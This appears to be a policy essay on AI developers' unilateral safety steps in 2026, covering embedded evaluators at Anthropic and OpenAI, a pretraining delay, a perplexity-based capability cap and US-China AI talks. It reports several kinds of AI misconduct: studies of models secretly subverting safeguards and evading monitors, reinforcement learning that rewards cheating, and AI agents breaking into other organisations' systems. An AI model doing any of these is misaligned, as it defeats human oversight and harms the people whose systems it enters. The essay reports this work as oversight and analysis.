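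On 5 November, METR published two reports on Anthropic that show how redaction works in practice. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a post that the work began well before the September pledge and was separate from it; the post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with staff.

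METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that the redactions had affected them, and list in general terms what it had to leave out. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup could show other companies how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but withholding the evidence means that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most to them.

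Publishing the speedup may not have hurt Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Another finding is better evidence of METR's independence. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the risk that AI would automate its research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that its models had already crossed that threshold in July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

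METR was already free to criticise Anthropic before the pledge. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, used non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The pledge mainly added a continuous presence inside the company and a wider choice of things to examine.

### What OpenAI agreed to

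OpenAI had also let in outside evaluators before Altman's promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each placed one researcher at the company to test how well OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

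Two METR employees and a third researcher also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had far worse judgement than human researchers. A longer stay would presumably have let them read more of the material themselves.

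In September OpenAI's security team questioned the three safety researchers who had raised concerns about architectures, and the company fired them a week later. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers denied mishandling anything and feared the company would use the case to close a channel to outside reviewers. Whichever account is right, the firings could make other employees wary of talking frankly to an evaluator.

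On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms below, apart from those for Anthropic, come largely from Mowshowitz's account and its quotations from the parties.

| Arrangement | People and time | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto. METR can dispute redactions publicly. |
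| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work secretly against their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports. Apollo can explain how redactions affect them. |
| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Not reported |
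| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, test results and safety documents | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want, but it can also reward successful cheating, which is why METR wants to study a reinforcement learning run. METR will choose its own priorities within the agreed scope, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote was narrower than METR had proposed. A second, broader METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.

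Apollo's team at OpenAI will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during use inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. One report will cover the first claim, and another will cover the rest. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

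Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This right is a clear improvement on the summer pilot. Apollo was careful about what it claimed, and called its announcement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026).

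Mowshowitz welcomed all four agreements and thought the evaluators well chosen, but argued that the access was "nothing like employee level". The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and they can speak only to certain people. His most serious complaint is that none of the four covers checking whether a company follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, which Amodei had described as the main job. All three fired researchers said OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled hearing auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access and wondering why that was necessary after what Altman had said.

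OpenAI described the agreements more favourably, as a first phase with access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". It said it had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and noted that norms for embedded assessments had not yet been standardised. This is fair up to a point. Under Osgood's loose rules on reciprocation, four limited assessments would be an entirely acceptable response to Anthropic. But they fall short of what Altman promised, and a rival deciding how far to trust OpenAI will probably judge it by that promise.

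In another post Mowshowitz extended the objection to both companies, writing that they were doing good things but not providing full employee-like access, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. The objection is much weaker against Anthropic, which within five weeks had given the nonprofit METR most of what it had promised. It still applies to model architecture and to Anthropic's other evaluators, who have more limited access than METR.

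Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that these arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The negotiations have dealt mostly with access and publication. None of the terms reported so far would require either company to change or stop anything in response to an evaluator's findings.

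### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

By early December, none of the other three large American developers, Google, Meta and xAI, seems to have announced an embedded evaluator. All three had signed the Accord, and Google DeepMind and xAI had endorsed Amodei's call.

Google DeepMind had worked on a different form of outside testing before September. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three DeepMind staff on a method in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This prevents a company from preparing its model for the questions, which ordinary outside tests often cannot do. But the evaluator learns only how the model answers, not how the company trained it or uses it internally.

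Outside evaluation suffers less than a pause would when some companies don't take part. Anthropic gives up some secrecy by admitting METR, and it gives up about as much whether or not Meta admits anyone. Each company that admits evaluators also adds to what the public knows, even if the others don't follow.

### The race to the top

Amodei expects rivals to follow for a different reason than Osgood did, which he calls a race to the top. In the second part of his essay, he wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. After a few did, he wrote, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes had a similar effect.

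Osgood expected a rival to respond because the initiator's conduct had changed how the rival saw the initiator's intentions. In a race to the top, OpenAI can still distrust Anthropic's intentions and copy it to avoid losing engineers. This could work even in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If recruits and customers reward restraint with more than the one point that a player gains by racing, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. This depends on people outside the race caring enough about restraint to reward it.

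That reward depends on what outsiders can see. A job candidate can easily find out whether a company has embedded evaluators, but is much less likely to know who picks the employees those evaluators interview. A company competing for recruits therefore has good reason to embed evaluators but less reason to accept the most demanding terms, which fits what OpenAI did. Customers may reward openness but still punish a delay, because they want the better model sooner. So the race to the top probably works better for transparency steps than for restraint steps.

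The initiator's motives are mixed too. Osgood wanted the first step to reassure the rival, while Amodei's mechanism works by taking recruits from it. The first company to adopt a practice benefits until its rivals follow, and they may dismiss the practice as marketing. Amodei also acknowledges that a company in the lead can do more to raise others' standards but speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic therefore encourages both a race towards better practices and a race towards superintelligence, which he considers a bad trade if even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates cite a practice to please Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

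### How safety frameworks spread after 2023

Company safety frameworks offer an earlier test of whether rivals follow a unilateral step. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) shows that Anthropic's largest rival had a similar policy by February 2024. This Preparedness Framework tracked four areas of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting autonomously. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. Meta followed in February 2025, when xAI also released a draft. All five companies therefore had a framework, or a draft of one, within about a year and a half.

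Amodei's theory predicts this pattern, but governments were pushing in the same direction. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to produce such frameworks. Meta and xAI published theirs around the deadline they had accepted there. The race to the top may explain OpenAI's quick response better than it explains Meta's and xAI's frameworks, although the timing alone cannot show whether recruits had anything to do with OpenAI's response.

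Having a framework also did not make a company slow down. In December 2024, Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* reported that the United States still had no binding rules on safety tests and that companies largely decided for themselves how to test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints a company could easily persuade itself to cut its tests "a little bit short" to stay in the race. Rivals copied Anthropic's document but did not show enough restraint to keep Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

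Outside evaluation has been slower to develop. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. METR received employee-like access three and a half years later.

### What prompted OpenAI's response

Altman answered Amodei within a day and promised the same kind of access, so the invitation almost certainly influenced the timing and wording of his promise. But it did not give OpenAI the idea of giving outsiders access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) already defended independent assessments of its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how several participants gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, then approved what it could disclose. The July pilot with METR and Redwood finished a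 month before Amodei's essay.

The summer's security incidents probably did more to make OpenAI willing to let in evaluators. The two companies that have let in embedded evaluators are also the two whose models are known to have broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Google, Meta and xAI heard the same invitation and signed the same Accord, but seem to have announced nothing comparable. This is thin evidence because it covers only five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had also worked with METR for years, which made an agreement easier.

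OpenAI linked the assessments to government in November, when it said they "also support our commitments" under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* takes this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act, but OpenAI did not say that. California sued the company in the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit is very unlikely to have led to the agreements, because an OpenAI spokeswoman had told The Wall Street Journal in October that the company would announce such collaborations "imminently". An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had been public since around the time of the Accord and may have added to the pressure.

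The Accord's greater effect may have been to let OpenAI deliver less. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's November announcement cited the Accord and left out Altman's promise. Four short assessments by respected outsiders look like compliance when measured against the Accord. If governments want companies to match Anthropic's step, as Amodei asked, their wording could either require rivals to give outside evaluators employee-like access or give those rivals an official reason to offer much less.

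## Anthropic's training delay and the replies to it, November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei added a restraint step to the transparency step he had taken in September. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model acquires its basic abilities by learning to predict text from a very large body of data. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse dangerous requests.

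According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and a thief who copied them could run the model. Alignment is how well a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

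UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work, which aims to make models more powerful, to teams working on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. As part of its security measures, Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

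Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might get longer. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a government agency extend the wait.

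The training delay also has an exception. Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller research projects inside Anthropic were continuing and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

In June, Anthropic argued that a laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than a coordinated pause, but it did not consider smaller steps. Amodei has now tried one, the training delay. He still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Until he answers, a rival thinking of matching the delay cannot tell where a longer exchange of such steps is meant to lead.

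### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap between two American companies, and about 12% to 23% of a six- to twelve-month lead over a Chinese company.

Tech Trenches, a technology blog critical of Anthropic, calls this a small sacrifice by the company's own standards. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. But a company that holds back a finished model can still use it internally and build on it. A delay in pretraining holds up everything that depends on the new model, so a six-week pretraining delay may set a company back more than a six-week release delay.

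METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled in a year, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At last year's rate, Anthropic would have needed about twelve weeks to make the progress it now makes in six, or between eight and eighteen weeks across METR's range. The delay therefore gives up more progress than it would have in 2025, but a company moving that fast can also catch up sooner, especially if its smaller experiments continue.

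Anthropic gives up less by waiting 14 days than the headline suggests, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. They lose only the new model's advantage over the old one for those two weeks. METR attributed around 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's own use of AI, so the wait at least applies to the main source of that speedup.

The delay would have more effect if new models came out faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If a model that advanced the frontier came out every 48 days, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for 29% of its time as the newest model. A 60-day wait would keep it out until after its successor had been released. Amodei understandably adopted only the shorter wait unilaterally and asked for a law to impose the longer one on everybody. The small first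 step fits Osgood's approach, but Osgood would then have waited for a rival to respond, whereas Amodei turned to Congress.

### What outsiders can confirm

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Tech Trenches points out that outsiders will not see pretraining begin either. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. If a training run slipped because computers arrived late or an experiment failed, the company could describe the delay as caution.

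The best evidence that Anthropic moved the date is its share prospectus of 26 October, in which the company said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to make its weights harder to steal. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus does not show how long the run would have been delayed anyway, or whether security was the only reason.

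The prospectus also weakens the delay as a signal. Osgood advised announcing such steps in advance and inviting a response, but Anthropic first disclosed the delay in a list of risks to shareholders, alongside a warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Mattera (2026), in *Anthropic's Mixed Message*, thought the filing gave no impression that extreme risks were slowing the company's work, and quoted its warning that failing to develop the most advanced models could hurt the business. Rivals may well have missed the delay too.

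When Amodei presented the delay as a matter of policy on 30 November, the month in which training should have started was over. He did not ask OpenAI or Google to delay their own training runs. The closest he came to an invitation was a post on X, where he said he was describing Anthropic's steps "in the hope that they'll be useful to others".

His stated motives make it harder for a rival to infer much about his intentions. Any company about to spend heavily on a model wants to protect it from theft, and an unreliable model is a poor product, so a company that cared only about winning might have accepted the same delay. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was weak evidence of goodwill for a similar reason. But a step that partly serves the company taking it is also easier for others to copy. OpenAI and Google have just as much reason to protect their weights, so each could match the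 delay without trusting Anthropic.

The staff transfers may be easier to check than the training date. More than a hundred people know whether their work has changed, and AI companies constantly hire from one another, so rivals could learn of it too. The 14-day wait is harder to check because, as Tech Trenches notes, the essay does not say that anyone will monitor it or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. The exemption also lets Anthropic decide what counts as safety work, and an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more capable.

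Critics also pointed to Anthropic's interests in regulation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) carries remarks by Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, who argued that rules only the largest laboratories could afford to follow would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress, which leaked in October, gave the suspicion some basis. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden some state rules on AI safety and let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state law, and Amodei argues in his essay that federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, doubts the charge of self-dealing, because companies usually capture regulators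 slowly and in private rather than through public argument. Still, competitors who had read the draft bill had reason to be wary of Amodei's November essay.

### The measure OpenAI proposed

On 22 November, eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), used *Perplexity and Intelligence* to publish the company's internal record of how well its models predict text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that frontier companies usually keep such figures secret. Pachocki wanted developers to use this measure, called perplexity, to set common limits on how capable their models could become.

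A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a test text of N tokens, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that really came next. The log-perplexity is then

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that was always certain and always right would have a log-perplexity of zero, so lower is better. Converting OpenAI's figures back into probabilities makes them easier to read. The middle column below gives the geometric mean of the probabilities for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, which are the usual choice.

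| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above about 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, which OpenAI expects but cannot name |

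Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to go past a common limit until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes his example of sufficient progress, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which examine the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (The Free Press Journal) reports his warning that AI-driven research could produce many rapid advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and that these would probably outpace improvements in monitoring.

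### Why laboratories' figures are hard to compare

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the score even when two models predict equally well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the negative logarithms for a file add up to 900 for each model. If one model splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that gap is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to a model that answers open mathematical problems. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this distortion.

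Choosing the test text is a harder problem. OpenAI tested its models on parts of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Rivals cannot run that test unless OpenAI shares the code, and a company that trains mostly on code will score better on it than one that trains mostly on books. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers laboratories' scores not directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

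Even OpenAI's own series may be distorted. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for changing how it split text after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve came from the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unused test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape.

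A larger difficulty is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they were released nearly three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through post-training and longer reasoning, and a limit on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of it.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much such a limit would slow progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and compared their perplexity, adjusted for differences in how they split text, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year. The best public models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress with perplexity held constant was about 52% as fast. Ivanov concludes that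 a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, with a margin of error from 35% to 75% of the current pace.

He warns that this may not hold for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, particularly if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into post-training. A company could also worsen its score on purpose. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. His results are more encouraging about the choice of test data, since it made little difference whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

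No one knows which score is dangerous, either. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level, and Pachocki conceded much the same. A first limit of, say, 0.70 would be a guess about abilities that OpenAI may not be testing for.

### Whether OpenAI reciprocated

OpenAI's publication of the figures could reasonably count as reciprocation. The company didn't wait for anyone else to publish first, and Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position. He linked to Amodei's September essay when he explained why shared safety measures were urgent. The publication was probably a response to that essay rather than to the training delay, unless OpenAI had noticed the passage in Anthropic's prospectus.

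OpenAI gave up nothing by proposing the limits. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, says he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI did not promise to stop at any level while others decided. The proposal requires mutual adoption, but it is not yet definite enough to be a conditional pledge.

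On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. It also says that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

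Altman and Brockman announced no new restraint in the essay, but they recalled that in September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI can therefore point to its own training pause, which came before Anthropic disclosed its delay. Altman and Brockman used the pause to argue for shared standards, so that progress could continue without "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", rather than to invite a similar pause. Anthropic had given similar reasons in February when it withdrew its promise to pause.

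Anthropic and OpenAI now agree on a good deal. Like OpenAI, Amodei would rather stop models at capability thresholds than ration computing power, according to UA.News, and both companies would make further progress depend on better safeguards. They differ mainly over enforcement. Amodei wants a government agency to set the thresholds and block models that cross them without adequate protection, while OpenAI's essay mentions neither a government role nor a penalty. Their common position makes an agreement easier to write, but both companies can keep training until there is one.

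Anthropic has not fully answered OpenAI either. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own perplexity scores, even if outsiders could at first compare only successive models from the same company. He added that Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do but has not named a specific alternative. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report is weaker for perplexity scores, which reveal a company's progress but not its methods. Washington faced a similar choice in 1963, as Etzioni noticed, once Moscow began making its own offers.

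### Google, Meta, xAI and the stock market

Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have announced a training delay, a waiting period or perplexity figures by early December. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, spoke publicly against handing society over to AI, but Meta announced none of these measures alongside his remark.

Google released models throughout the period. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding-agent index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Some of Amodei's critics contrasted his appeal for a speed limit with Google's pace. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

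These releases are poor evidence of exploitation. Neon came out twelve days before Amodei's essay, and Google must have begun developing it well before Anthropic's prospectus appeared in October. The reported shift in customers' spending towards Google rests on one day's data, from before the essay. Even a lasting shift might only mean that customers preferred Neon for coding. Anthropic could not have sold the postponed model in November, because its pretraining would only just have begun. The hold on new releases could lose the company customers sooner than the training delay, but Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had gone on sale three weeks before the essay.

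The share price is no clearer a measure of the delay's cost. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. On the day of the essay they rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. Tech Trenches took the morning's rise of about 7% as a sign that investors did not regard six weeks as a cost. It also noted that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. Investors had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus since October, so it might have affected the price earlier. Some may also have expected the company to lose ground but welcomed better protection against theft.

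Any loss to Anthropic will probably appear in 2027, when customers can compare its postponed model with Google's and OpenAI's. Even then, it will be hard to separate the effect of the six-week delay from the effects of other differences between the models.

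## First steps between the United States and China on AI

Anthropic and OpenAI can slow their own work, but they cannot make commitments for the United States or China. The closest any government has come to a unilateral initiative on AI concerned the technology's role in nuclear weapons.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. They made the commitment in a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the American Nuclear Posture Review repeated it that October. Bidgood and Revill count steps by a group of states as unilateral, so this one qualifies, but the three governments called it long-standing policy and did not have to change anything.

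In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said publicly that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. In September about 60 countries, meeting in Seoul to discuss military uses of AI, endorsed a document with nearly the same language on nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. On 16 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

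The two leaders made the Lima statement together, after their officials had begun talks on AI in Geneva, and Russia took no part. This makes it less clearly a case of reciprocation, though it came six months after Dean's invitation. The statement was also narrower than the 2022 commitment, which covered the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. A government could keep the Lima promise and still use an AI system to warn its leaders of incoming missiles.

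China probably gave up nothing by making the Lima statement. No nuclear power is known to have planned to leave the launch decision to a machine, and China's leaders have always controlled their weapons centrally. But if China gave up nothing, it is odd that it took more than two years to agree. Tong Zhao thinks Beijing tends to oppose sensible measures when Washington proposes them, which may explain part of the delay. The statement is therefore some evidence that China had become more willing to agree with the United States in public, but hardly any evidence about its nuclear forces.

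China, which has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, had also proposed in 2024 that the recognised nuclear powers make that promise to one another. In his contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, Zhao advises other governments to ask Beijing what would make such a promise credible instead of dismissing the proposal. Each side had asked the other to copy a pledge that it found easy to keep itself. The Chinese pledge would have been harder for the United States, which keeps the option of first use partly to reassure its allies. China agreed to the American request, which was the easier of the two to meet, so the exchange is little evidence of how either government would respond to a harder one.

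### The incident channel and the dialogue

President Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Washington visit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the next round would be in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence".

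The two governments also emphasised different purposes. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that in the Chinese account of the September talks, Xi said the countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. Such an exchange could help developers in both countries, whereas talks about misuse need not involve them.

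The channel existed mainly on paper. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, notes that it had no starting date. Nor had the governments said which incidents would justify using it or what each would tell the other. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested how it might work:

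- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.
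- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents in research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Anything that affected the command of nuclear weapons, she said, should reach both leaders quickly.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. In September, during trade talks in the United States, the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Their new trade council met by video in mid-November, but the Chinese summary in Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council* (2026) lists tariffs and farm trade and does not mention AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session by early December, so they met the deadline only if the leaders' conversation counts as the exchange.

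That conversation produced a broader but less precise statement than the one in Lima. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. In the same sentence, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second promise is narrower, because an army could let a drone choose a single target on its own without breaking it. Xinhua published more general remarks by Xi, who called on the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would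 work.

Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would start.

The governments negotiated these agreements and announced them together, so the agreements are not evidence that a rival will answer a unilateral step. An incident channel, like the hotline of 1963, is also useful only if both sides take part. But the agreements do suggest that neither side wants to mistake an accident for an attack, even while both race. On that narrow subject, the two countries are probably in something like the assurance game, and a first step could work. For example, the United States could require its companies to report serious incidents and begin notifying Beijing of those that reached Chinese systems,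 before the two sides agree on a threshold.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He still sees some value in them because talks could help each government understand the risks and build a little confidence.

### Amodei, Trump and Drexler

The last part of Amodei's September plan is coordination between governments. He described four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on plainly dangerous uses of AI at the bottom to a full pause at the top, and would keep controls on chip exports in the meantime. Starting at the bottom would fit Osgood's advice to begin with small risks, but every level requires an agreement, so neither government can reach it alone. Amodei also argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United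 States' lead in AI". He meant this to reassure American readers, but China has most reason to dislike this part of the plan.

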